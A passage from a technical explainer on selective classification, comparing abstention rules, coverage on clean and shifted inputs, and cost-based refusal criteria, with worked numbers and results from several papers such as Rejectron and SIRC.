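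Measured risk stayed below the target throughout. But the 17,556 spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, and predictions for spectra of the same molecule may well be right or wrong together. If so, the calibration half contains less independent evidence than the binomial bound assumes, as with Gurram's receipts.

### Pricing errors and abstentions

Chow's rule needs costs instead of a target. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention c. If the top class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the program should answer when

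p ≥ 1 − c.

If a wrong diagnosis does ten times as much harm as referring a patient to a doctor, the relative harm of abstaining, c, is 0.1, and the program answers when its top class probability, p, is at least 1 − c = 0.9. With K classes, p is never below 1/K, so a program with c ≥ 1 − 1/K always answers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv object that such costs are often hard to state, for example when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. Suppose a network is right only 85% of the time when its top probability is 0.95. With c = 0.1, the program answers at an average cost of 0.15, although abstaining would cost only 0.10.

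*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the rule depends only on which side of 1 − c the probability falls, so the probability doesn't have to be exact. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the program answers at both p = 0.88 and p = 0.96.

With labelled data, one can also set the threshold without probabilities by choosing the one that minimises the number of errors plus c times the number of abstentions. This works for any uncertainty score. In the ten-input example from the first section, with c = 0.2, the total is lowest when the model answers four inputs, with no errors and six abstentions (6 × 0.2 = 1.2). With c = 0.4, the total is lowest when it answers seven, with one error and three abstentions (1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2).

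### Separating clean from out-of-distribution inputs

Someone with a sample of out-of-distribution inputs can choose the threshold that best separates them from clean ones. A common criterion is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, where a "positive" is an abstention. The true-positive rate is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the program refuses, or 1 minus shifted coverage. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it refuses, or 1 minus clean coverage. The rule therefore picks the threshold that maximizes clean coverage minus shifted coverage. Kumar and colleagues use the same criterion to separate inputs on which their program should abstain from those it should answer.

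This criterion doesn't account for how often unusual inputs occur. Suppose one threshold gives 95% coverage on clean inputs and 60% on out-of-distribution inputs, while a stricter one gives 80% and 30%. The criterion selects the stricter threshold because the gap grows from 35 to 50 points. But if only 10 of every 1,000 inputs are out of distribution, the stricter threshold withholds about 149 more answers on clean inputs and only three more on out-of-distribution ones.

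The threshold also depends on the available sample. *SHIFT-JEV* estimates the risk of an error with a model fitted to ordinary data and two stand-in shifts, a set of science questions and a set of texts labelled by emotion. This model learned to predict a high risk of error for inputs far from the reference data. That approach worked for some new shifts, such as classifying requests with many possible intents. It failed on a set of new classes that were far from the reference data but easy, and on knowledge questions that resembled the familiar data but that the language model confidently got wrong.

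### Choosing on the test data

A study can also set its thresholds on the test data. This does little harm if the study uses only the 95% quantile of the clean test scores. Every method then has a measured clean coverage of exactly 95%, but the results don't include the sampling error that a deployed program would have.

Using test labels to set the threshold is worse. On the ten inputs from the first section, a threshold of 0.12 gives zero risk at 40% coverage, which means four correct answers out of four. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true risk of up to 53%, even before allowing for the bias from choosing the threshold because it looked good.

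A study also should not set a separate threshold for each shifted test set, such as one for light fog and another for heavy fog, unless the deployed program would have information on which kind of fog is present.

### When the distribution changes

The quantile rule and SGR both assume that calibration inputs and future inputs come from the same distribution. After a shift, the quantile rule still holds for clean inputs, but coverage on shifted inputs can be anything from 0 to 100%. SGR's cap on the error rate among answers no longer applies, because that rate depends on which inputs arrive.

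Chow's rule applies to each input separately, so with exact label probabilities it stays optimal under a pure covariate shift, which changes how often each input occurs but not the probability of each label given the input. Real networks estimate these probabilities from training data, and the estimates tend to get worse on inputs unlike that data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested selective classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital, and found that they became confidently wrong as the shift grew.

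Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a threshold set under one condition still works under others. They set thresholds for a LiDAR car detector that capped the share of false detections among those it accepted, then used them unchanged at greater distances, in rain and on another dataset with its own detector. In each case, some thresholds let the share of false detections rise above the cap. Others met the cap but rejected most of the correct detections. They calculated these results as if every frame were independent, although consecutive frames of a drive show much the same scene. When they treated whole recordings as the independent units instead, the datasets were too small to show that any threshold met its cap, and no violation was conclusive either.

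In rain, the detector's AUROC did not fall even though some thresholds failed. This can happen when a shift makes errors more common but leaves the scores of correct and wrong predictions distributed as before. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of correct predictions and 30% of wrong ones. If 5% of all predictions are wrong, selective risk is 0.015/0.870, or 1.7%. If such a shift raises the share of wrong predictions to 20%, AUROC stays the same but selective risk rises to 0.060/0.780, or 7.7%. A good AUROC on shifted data is therefore no evidence that the old threshold still meets its target.

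Under covariate shift, reweighting can sometimes restore a risk guarantee. Each calibration input gets a weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that errors on inputs that have become more common count for more. This requires that the probability of each label given the input stays the same and that every kind of new input was possible under the old distribution. For example, reweighting cannot make calibration data without fog represent foggy inputs. The ratio must also be known or estimated, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that a finite-sample guarantee must account for errors in estimating it.

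Reweighting cannot help with semantic shift, because however you weight the errors on handwritten digits, you can't predict from them that every answer to a picture of a cat will be wrong. Adversarial inputs break the assumption differently, because an attacker can search for inputs that pass the threshold after the owner has set it.

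## The trade-off between clean and shifted coverage

Raising the abstention threshold lets a classifier answer more inputs of every kind, so clean and shifted coverage rise together. Plotting clean coverage against shifted coverage at every threshold shows the trade-off for a given score. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the classifier refuses every input, to (1, 1), where it answers every input. If the score has the same distribution on clean and shifted inputs, the curve is the diagonal. The better the score separates them, the further the curve rises above the diagonal.

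### The same curve in out-of-distribution detection

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection draw this curve too, but call it an ROC curve. A detector accepts inputs that seem to come from the training distribution and rejects the others. If clean inputs are the "positives" and accepting an input means answering it, then

true-positive rate = clean coverage

false-positive rate = shifted coverage

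The widely used false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95) is therefore shifted coverage at 95% clean coverage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) names it and AUROC as the standard metrics of OpenOOD, a large benchmark for out-of-distribution detectors. Some papers count out-of-distribution inputs, rather than clean ones, as positives. AUROC stays the same, but FPR@95 becomes the share of clean inputs refused when the program refuses 95% of the shifted ones.

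Suppose uncertainty scores are normally distributed with mean 0 on clean inputs and mean 2 on shifted inputs, and with standard deviation 1 on both. At threshold t, clean coverage is Φ(t) and shifted coverage is Φ(t − 2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

| Threshold | Clean coverage | Shifted coverage | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99% | 63% | 36 |
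| 1.64 | 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 1.28 | 90% | 24% | 66 |
| 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| 0.84 | 80% | 12% | 68 |
| 0.00 | 50% | 2% | 48 |

Lowering clean coverage from 95% to 80% cuts shifted coverage from 36% to 12%. If one study reported 95% and 36%, and another reported 80% and 12%, they would seem to describe two different methods, although only the threshold differs.

AUROC is the probability that a random shifted input has a higher uncertainty score than a random clean one, which here is 0.92. It also equals 1 minus the shifted coverage averaged evenly over clean coverages from 0 to 100%. That average is 8%, far below the 36% at 95% clean coverage, partly because half of the range lies below 50% clean coverage, where shifted coverage never exceeds 2.3%. Few people would run a classifier at such low clean coverage. Two scores with the same AUROC can also have different shifted coverage at 95%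 clean coverage, because their curves can cross.

This differs from the error-detection AUROC, which compares correct predictions with wrong ones, and a score can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

A curve describes one score on one network and one shifted dataset. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores on several networks, ranking them by AURC and AUGRC. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the top classes did best when the shifted data were close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the network's internal features became more competitive on more distant data. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured the error in reconstructing those features from a simplified version.

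### A ceiling on the difference

No score can push clean coverage arbitrarily far above shifted coverage. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of input x among clean and shifted inputs, and g(x) the probability that the program answers it. Then

clean coverage − shifted coverage = Σ g(x) · (P(x) − Q(x))

≤ Σ (P(x) − Q(x)), summed only over inputs with P(x) > Q(x)

because g(x) lies between 0 and 1. The last sum is the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.)

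If the score in the example is itself the input, the total variation distance is 2Φ(1) − 1, or 0.68. The threshold t = 1 gives coverages of 84% and 16%, so the difference between them reaches this limit. If the score is instead computed from a photograph, the limit of 0.68 applies only to rules that use that score. If the distributions of the photographs differ more than those of their scores, a better score could exceed 0.68.

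When the distance between the clean and shifted distributions is small, a program with high clean coverage must also have high shifted coverage. For example, at a distance of 0.10, any program that answers 95% of clean inputs must answer at least 85% of shifted ones.

However, a large distance between clean and shifted inputs doesn't make a large difference in coverage desirable. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model saw either 15 to 18 frames of each video or only 6, and stated its confidence in each answer. At the same confidence threshold, coverage was 63.7% with 15 to 18 frames and 53.7% with 6. About 9% of the answers were wrong in both cases.

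Counting the frames would separate the two conditions perfectly, so the total variation distance is 1. A rule that abstained whenever there were only 6 frames could have had 100% clean coverage and 0% shifted coverage. It would also have withheld correct answers to about half of the questions.

### The best possible score

The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) identifies the best score at every clean coverage, not only where the difference is largest. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of clean and shifted inputs. Among all rules with a given clean coverage, the lowest shifted coverage belongs to the rule that answers when the likelihood ratio

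p(x) / q(x)

is at least some constant γ.

The proof compares this rule with any other rule that has the same clean coverage. The other rule refuses some inputs with ratios of at least γ and instead answers some with ratios below γ. These two groups are equally common among clean inputs. But an input's density among shifted inputs is its clean density divided by the ratio, so the group with the lower ratios is more common among shifted inputs. The other rule answers that group, so it has higher shifted coverage.

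Any score that sorts inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio is as good as the ratio itself. In the normal example, the logarithm of the ratio is 2 − 2u, so sorting by uncertainty u is optimal, and no other rule based on u can get shifted coverage below 36% at 95% clean coverage.

Now suppose the shifted scores also have mean 0 but a standard deviation of 3. The ratio is highest at u = 0 and falls in both directions, so unusually low scores are also a sign of shift. Answering whenever u is at most 1.64 gives 95% clean coverage and 71% shifted coverage. Answering only when u is between −1.96 and 1.96 gives the same clean coverage and 49% shifted coverage.

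In practice, p and q are unknown. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) also applies the lemma to a different pair of groups, the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and those it labels wrongly, shifted or not. The ideal score is then p_c(x)/p_w(x), where p_c and p_w are the densities of these two groups. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is a constant times the odds that the classifier is right about x. It therefore ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule and gives the lowest selective risk at any coverage.

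The two ratios can lead to opposite decisions. If a network easily recognises a truck in fog, the high correct-to-wrong ratio favours answering, but the low clean-to-shifted ratio favours abstaining. Heng and Soh's theory is therefore about avoiding errors, not about keeping shifted coverage low.

Some familiar scores are optimal in this sense under strict conditions. Maximum softmax probability is optimal if it equals the true probability of a correct answer. The margin between the two largest raw outputs is optimal if that condition holds and nearly all the probability falls on the top two classes.

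Heng and Soh also build new scores from a network's features, the internal numbers it computes its output from. They divide the training inputs into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Δ-KNN compares a new input's distances to the nearest examples in each group and gives higher confidence if the correctly classified ones are closer. Δ-MDS instead uses the distance to the average features of each class, adjusted for how much the features vary. Δ-KNN approaches the ideal ratio as the training set grows, and Δ-MDS ranks inputs in the same order as that ratio if the features in each group are normally distributed.

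They tested the scores on two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, using ImageNet alone and ImageNet mixed with shifted versions such as sketches and corrupted photographs. They also tested a text classifier on Amazon reviews. The table gives AURC on Cattelan and Silva's scale, where a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random ranking averages 1.

| Score | CLIP, average of 7 datasets | EVA, average of 4 datasets | Amazon reviews, shifted |
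|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Distance to nearest training inputs (KNN) | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Δ-KNN | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.401 |

Separating right from wrong training examples more than halved the KNN result on CLIP. But the margin, which needs no training data, accounts for most of the improvement over maximum softmax probability on images. On the reviews, the best combination was Δ-MDS plus maximum softmax probability, which reached 0.387, only slightly better than maximum softmax probability alone.

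The new scores learn from the training data what errors look like, so they should work best when errors on shifted inputs resemble those in training. They also need labels. On ImageNet, Δ-KNN plus margin scored 0.187 with all the labelled training images, but 0.245 with about one per class, almost the same as the margin alone (0.246). The test sets mix clean and shifted inputs, and AURC averages over all thresholds, so the results don't show shifted coverage at any particular clean coverage.

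### Learning with an arbitrary shift

A score built only from clean data gives no guarantee about errors after an arbitrary shift. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that a learner can have such a guarantee if it also uses unlabelled shifted inputs. They call this PQ learning, after the clean distribution P and the shifted distribution Q.

Their main theorem covers classifiers with two labels. It assumes that the true labelling rule f belongs to a known class C and is the same for clean and shifted inputs, but it allows any P and Q. The class must have a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible combination. The learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to answer. With probability at least 1 − δ,

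share of clean inputs refused ≤ ε\*

share of shifted inputs answered wrongly ≤ 2ε\*

where ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The second share divides by all shifted inputs, like the generalized risk, not only by the answered ones.

Linear classifiers with ten input features have d = 11. With a million inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε\* is 3.6%. The theorem then guarantees at least 96.4% clean coverage and wrong answers on at most 7.2% of shifted inputs. With 100,000 of each, the guarantees weaken to 89.6% and 20.8%.

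The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data equally well but disagree about the shifted inputs:

1. Train a classifier h in C that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training input, find the one that disagrees with h on the most shifted inputs that the program would still answer.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε\* of the shifted sample, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

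Few errors remain because f is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε\* of the shifted sample, f would differ from h on those inputs and the search would continue.

Rejectron never refuses a training input, because all the candidate classifiers agree on those inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε\* of the shifted sample, so there are at most 1/ε\* rounds. A refusal rule that uses so few classifiers and accepts all n training inputs will seldom refuse new clean ones.

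### Why the theorem does not bound shifted coverage

No fixed limit on shifted coverage would suit every Q. If Q equals P, the program should answer almost everything. If the shifted inputs lie far from the training data, several classifiers in C may fit the training data and still disagree about all of them, so only refusal is safe. The theorem therefore limits wrong answers on shifted inputs but sets no limit on shifted coverage. It also limits refusals on clean inputs, because a program could otherwise avoid errors by refusing everything.

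The total variation bound still guarantees that shifted coverage is at least clean coverage minus the distance between P and Q. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the same inequality in terms of refusals and show that it can be very loose. Suppose a program is trained on 100 equally common mushroom species and then tested on ten equally common species, nine of them familiar. The distance is 0.91, so if the program never refuses a familiar species, the bound guarantees shifted coverage of only 9%. Its actual shifted coverage is at least 90%, because it answers on all nine familiar species.

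If the clean distribution P and the shifted distribution Q were known, a classifier could answer only when the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/ε. Every refused input would then have P(x) < ε · Q(x), so the classifier would refuse less than a fraction ε of clean inputs. Errors on answered inputs would be at most 1/ε times as common on shifted data as on clean data. With ε = 1%, a classifier with a clean error rate of 0.01% would answer at most 1% of shifted inputs wrongly.

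Samples are generally not enough to learn this rule. Even telling whether two distributions are identical or have no overlap can take on the order of √N samples, where N is the number of possible inputs. For 28-by-28 images in pure black and white, that is about 10¹¹⁸ samples. Rejectron avoids this problem because it needs to find only the inputs on which classifiers in C disagree.

Without a shift, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, but the ε\* in this guarantee shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving ε\* takes about four times as much data instead of twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class.

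Noise adds another limit. If the best classifier in C has an error rate of η on both distributions, there are cases in which the refusal rate on clean inputs and the error rate on shifted inputs add up to at least √(η/8), however much data the learner has. For η = 2%, this lower bound is 5%.

The unlabelled shifted inputs are essential because an adversary who finds one error can repeat it. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained SelectiveNet on eight lower-case letters. It answered 79% of the ordinary letters and 54% of a test set in which half were capitals. In another test set, half of the images were near-copies of eight letters that a different classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet answered 76% of these inputs, with a reported error rate of 77%. (Since half of that set consists of ordinary letters, which it almost always got right, the error rate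 probably covers only the copies.)

A score fixed in advance gives each copy of an input about the same value as the original, no matter how many copies arrive. Goldwasser and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and refused inputs that looked like test inputs. With a suitable threshold, this kept both errors and refusals of clean inputs low on the two test sets. The second classifier in effect estimates the ratio of the density of clean inputs to that of shifted inputs.

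### Computational limits and extensions

Step 2 of Rejectron can be the bottleneck. The algorithm labels the training inputs as h does, gives the shifted inputs the opposite labels, and searches C for the classifier with the fewest errors on these labels, counting errors on training inputs much more heavily. The theory assumes a subroutine that can do this search, but finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on arbitrary labelled data is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

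Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, replaced this subroutine with a weaker one. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, uses a "reliable" learner, which only has to handle one-sided label noise. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), they also proved that PQ learning and reliable learning are computationally equivalent, so a fast algorithm for either would give a fast one for the other. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) then gave the first complete algorithms for linear classifiers and some other basic classes that remain efficient as the number of input features grows.

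*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses Rejectron as the starting point for a more practical tool, a statistical test of whether a shift is harmful.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions. In imitation learning, a program learns to choose actions from recordings of an expert. Suppose a car company has video and steering data from its drivers in one city, but only dashcam footage from another. The program should rarely stop early in the first city, and it should drive almost as well as the expert in the second until it stops. These requirements correspond to high clean coverage and few errors on shifted inputs.

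If Rejectron ran separately at each step of a drive, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The new algorithm, SeqRejectron, checks whole sequences instead. It follows one policy that fits the recordings and compares it with a small set of "validator" policies that also fit them. It stops as soon as any validator would act differently.

A few validators are enough. If you draw nine validators and one more policy at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry the extra policy has at most a 10% chance of being the first to disagree. Goel and colleagues use game theory to turn this into a random choice of validators that works against every policy in the class, including the unknown expert's. The number of recordings needed then does not grow with the number of steps, if the total cost of a drive is bounded and the policy uses the same parameters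 at every step.

The theory again gives few guarantees for shifted coverage. Goel and colleagues bound how often the program stops in the test environment, but only when the total variation distance is limited. The bound also includes an extra term, because the program's own actions can lead it into situations that the expert never encountered.

Computation is also harder. For deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given situation, selecting validators requires a subroutine for multiple-instance learning, where labels apply to groups of examples instead of single ones. For policies that choose actions at random, no efficient reduction to a standard learning problem is known. Even with a single step, the number of labelled examples these policies need can grow as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies.

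Goel and colleagues therefore tested a simpler heuristic in a simulated moon landing, with 30 training recordings made without wind and 30 unlabelled ones made in wind. They sampled policies that roughly fit the training recordings and chose as validators the three that disagreed most with the learned policy in wind. As they loosened the stopping threshold, handovers to the expert soon became very rare without wind but remained much more common in wind.

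## When a shifted input should be answered

Studies that compare methods by three coverages treat low shifted coverage as a merit. Whether it is one depends on how many of the answers would have been wrong. For any population of inputs,

wrong answers per input received = coverage × selective risk

correct answers per input received = coverage × (1 − selective risk)

Under semantic shift, such as when a digit classifier receives pictures of cats, every answer is wrong. Selective risk is therefore always 100%, and the number of wrong answers per input equals shifted coverage. Lower shifted coverage is better in this case, because a ten-point reduction prevents ten errors per 100 inputs and loses no correct answers.

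Under covariate shift, the network may well recognise a truck photographed in fog. Abstaining then loses a correct answer, but coverage on shifted inputs falls by the same amount as if abstaining had prevented an error.

### Two scores on blurred photographs

Suppose a shaky camera produces 1,000 blurred photographs of known classes, and a classifier labels 800 of them correctly. The classifier has two uncertainty scores. The error score is good at identifying the classifier's mistakes, and the blur score mostly measures how blurred the photograph is.

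| | Error score | Blur score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 672 | 360 |
| Wrong answers | 28 | 40 |
| Correct answers withheld | 128 | 440 |
| Shifted coverage | 70% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong answers per input received | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The blur score makes 12 more errors than the error score and withholds 312 more correct answers, even though it wins by 30 points on shifted coverage. If each error adds a loss of 1 and each abstention adds a loss of c, the total loss is 28 + 300c for the error score and 40 + 600c for the blur score, so the error score has the lower loss for any c ≥ 0.

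Now suppose the 1,000 photographs show objects of unknown classes and the two coverages stay the same. With the error score, the model gives 700 wrong answers, and with the blur score it gives 400, so the blur score is better. We can't tell which case applies from the coverages of 70% and 40% alone.

On known classes, the classifier's accuracy is a useful reference point for coverage. If it classifies 800 of 1,000 shifted photographs correctly, the best coverage is 80%, provided the score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A program that answers 40% of the photographs withholds at least 400 correct answers, however good its score, and one that answers 90% gets at least 100 wrong.

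### The case for refusing anyway

Low coverage on shifted inputs limits the share of those inputs that get wrong answers, whatever the kind of shift. A program that answers 10% of shifted inputs can be wrong on at most 10% of all shifted inputs. This limit needs no labels, which are often missing for shifted data, and unlike a risk guarantee from clean calibration data, it holds even if the classifier fails completely. However, the program also withholds an unknown number of correct answers.

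A strong shift can also destroy the information needed to determine the label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat a shift as covariate only to the extent that the label remains recoverable. They added simulated clouds to satellite and aerial images and classified them with 16 pretrained networks. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five severity levels and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers the whole image. At 15% accuracy, a classifier with a perfect uncertainty score should still abstain on 85% of the images, even though they all belong to known classes.

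Between these extremes, a report of coverage on shifted inputs should also include selective risk, measured on labelled shifted data. Selective risk alone is not enough, because a program that answers only the easiest blurred photograph may have a risk of zero.

### Charging for both kinds of failure

A deployed program usually receives a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, define a single risk for such a mixture. They count only semantic shift as out-of-distribution. A correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer on a known class costs β, and any answer on an unknown class costs 1 − β. The risk is the average cost of an answer. If a share α of the inputs is clean, this comes to

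R = [αβE + (1 − α)(1 − β)S] / [αC + (1 − α)S]

where C is clean coverage, S is coverage on the unknown classes, and E is the share of clean inputs that the program answers wrongly. The user can choose β to reflect the relative harm, but α depends on the inputs that arrive, and the user may know little about it.

Comparing methods by coverage uses C and S but not E, which can reverse the result. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine datasets of other classes, from close relatives of the known classes to random noise. For each score, they set the threshold so that the program kept 95% of its correct clean answers. The table gives averages over the nine datasets and five training runs. Clean coverage and the error counts follow from the network's clean error rate of 19%.

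| Score | Clean errors answered | Clean coverage | Coverage on unknown classes | Wrong answers per 1,000 inputs, 10% unknown | Wrong answers per 1,000 inputs, 50% unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.1% | 86.9% | 43.3% | 132 | 266 |
| Softmax entropy | 54.1% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 131 | 243 |
| Energy | 69.8% | 90.2% | 35.3% | 155 | 243 |
| ViM | 78.1% | 91.8% | 38.1% | 172 | 265 |
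| SIRC | 54.0% | 87.2% | 30.1% | 122 | 202 |

Energy is a score computed from the network's raw outputs, log Σ exp(vₖ), instead of from the softmax. It has higher coverage than maximum softmax probability on clean inputs and lower coverage on unknown classes, which is better on both measures. However, both scores result in the same number of correct clean answers, so Energy's additional clean coverage consists entirely of errors. If 10% of inputs belong to unknown classes, using Energy results in 155 errors per 1,000 inputs, compared with 132 for maximum softmax probability. Energy results in fewer errors only when unknown classes exceed about 30% of the inputs. At 10%, it would do less total harm only if an answer on an unknown class were almost four times as harmful as an ordinary error.

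Xia and Bouganis explain that a detector can better separate clean from out-of-distribution inputs by giving the out-of-distribution inputs lower confidence or by giving misclassified clean inputs higher confidence. Both raise its detection score, but a program meant to avoid errors benefits only from lower confidence on inputs from unknown classes. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, Energy's whole advantage over maximum softmax probability came from giving misclassified clean inputs higher confidence.

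A detector's coverage can also vary greatly between datasets. ViM combines Energy with a measure of how far an input's internal features lie outside the main directions of the training features. With ViM, the classifier answered 0.3% of the random-noise images and 80% of those from classes similar to the known ones. With maximum softmax probability, it answered 57% and 60%. Average coverage on shifted inputs therefore depends heavily on which datasets a study includes.

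Their own method, SIRC, keeps the softmax score and raises the uncertainty only when the features look unfamiliar. With the settings they recommend,

u = (softmax uncertainty) × (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

where z measures how familiar the features look, in standard deviations from the clean average. For a typical clean input (z = 0) the multiplier is 1.05, so the ranking hardly changes. It is 2 at z = −3 and 21 at z = −6. The version in the table uses entropy and the same feature measure as ViM. It answers about as many clean errors as entropy alone but eight points fewer inputs from unknown classes. The nine datasets contain only unknown classes, so the results don't show how often SIRC would refuse a recognisable truck because fog makes its features look unusual.

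### The rule with the lowest joint cost

SIRC's formula is a heuristic. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the rule that a program should follow if it knew all the probabilities. They minimise

(1 − c_fn) · (share of clean inputs answered wrongly) + c_fn · (shifted coverage)

subject to a limit on the share of all inputs that the program may refuse. Here c_fn, between 0 and 1, is the cost of answering an out-of-distribution input. Shifted coverage therefore counts as a cost, but only alongside clean errors, and the limit rules out refusing everything.

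One can replace the limit with a price c_in for refusing a clean input. With c_out as the price of answering an out-of-distribution one, a clean error costs w = 1 − c_in − c_out. Take an input x with density p(x) among clean inputs and q(x) among shifted ones, and let e(x) be the probability that its most likely known class is wrong. Answering contributes w · p(x) · e(x) + c_out · q(x) to the total, and refusing contributes c_in · p(x). Dividing by p(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to refuse when

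w · e(x) + c_out · q(x)/p(x) > c_in

If c_out is zero, only the error probability matters and this is Chow's rule. If w is zero, only the density ratio matters and the rule is the likelihood-ratio test from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Otherwise, the required confidence depends on how unusual the input is. With c_in and c_out both 0.2, an input that never occurs among shifted inputs needs a top-class probability of at least 67%. An input half as common among shifted inputs as among clean ones needs at least 83%, and the program refuses any input that is more common among shifted inputs than clean ones.

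A fixed threshold on softmax confidence cannot reproduce this rule. Suppose a network trained only on cats and dogs also receives photographs of foxes. One photograph has true probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0 for fox, and another has 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. At best, the network learns the probabilities of cat and dog given that the animal is one or the other, so its confidence in cat is 0.60 for the first photograph and 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90 for the second. It is therefore more confident about the photograph that probably shows a fox. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this, there may be no fixed confidence threshold that agrees with the best rule.

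When only clean data is available, Narasimhan and colleagues approximate this rule by combining an existing error-detection score with an existing out-of-distribution score, which they use in place of the density ratio. If they also have an unlabelled sample that mixes clean and shifted inputs, they train the network to estimate both quantities.

Narasimhan and colleagues' objective suits semantic shift better than covariate shift, because it penalises every answer on an out-of-distribution input, even a correct one. They define such inputs as coming from any distribution other than the training one, so the rule would refuse foggy photographs of trucks that the network recognises easily. If fog leaves the label probabilities unchanged, penalising only wrong answers on shifted inputs would change the second term to c_out · e(x) · q(x)/p(x). That term is zero when the label is certain, so the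 program would answer no matter how much more common such photographs are in fog.

### Counting failures whatever their cause

Another way to avoid rewarding needless refusals is to score each answer only on whether it is right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, Jaeger's team argued that research on misclassification, out-of-distribution detection and selective classification pursues similar goals with incompatible benchmarks. The team's benchmark, FD-Shifts, treats all three as failure detection and uses AURC as the main metric. A correct label on a corrupted photograph counts as a success, while a wrong label, or any label on an image from an unknown class, counts as a failure.

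FD-Shifts covers corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses of known classes, and new classes. Its data include tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Maximum softmax probability beat more elaborate scores on most of the shifts. The exception was new classes in visibly different kinds of images, where methods built for out-of-distribution detection did better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a later study by Bungert and colleagues (2023), in which no advanced score consistently outperformed maximum softmax probability on four biomedical image datasets.

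Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own benchmark separates the two tasks again. The first is to distinguish correct from wrong predictions on clean test images, and the second is to distinguish correctly classified clean images from images of unknown classes. The second task leaves out misclassified clean images, so whether a score treats them as out-of-distribution does not affect its result there. The benchmark used four collections of small images as training data, with one convolutional network under three training methods and one vision transformer. It grouped scores whose ranks did not differ significantly.

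| Task | Leading scores, convolutional network | Leading scores, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors on clean images | Softmax-based | Softmax-based |
| Unknown classes, near | Energy and largest raw output | No single family |
| Unknown classes, intermediate | Distance to class averages or decision boundaries, and Energy | Feature reconstruction error |
| Unknown classes, far | Distance to class averages, boundaries or training examples | Mostly residual-based scores and pNML |

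(The score pNML estimates how well a network could fit each possible label for an input if it were allowed to adjust to that label.)

A study that reported only shifted coverage on far classes would tend to favour scores that are not the best at finding ordinary errors. A program has to handle both far classes and ordinary errors, usually with one score and one threshold. The benchmark's out-of-distribution sets all contain unknown classes, so it cannot show whether its leading detectors would reject too many correct answers under covariate shift.

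### How well scores rank errors as the shift grows

On known classes, abstention helps only if wrong answers have higher uncertainty than correct ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a program falls short of a perfect ranking by its selective classification gap:

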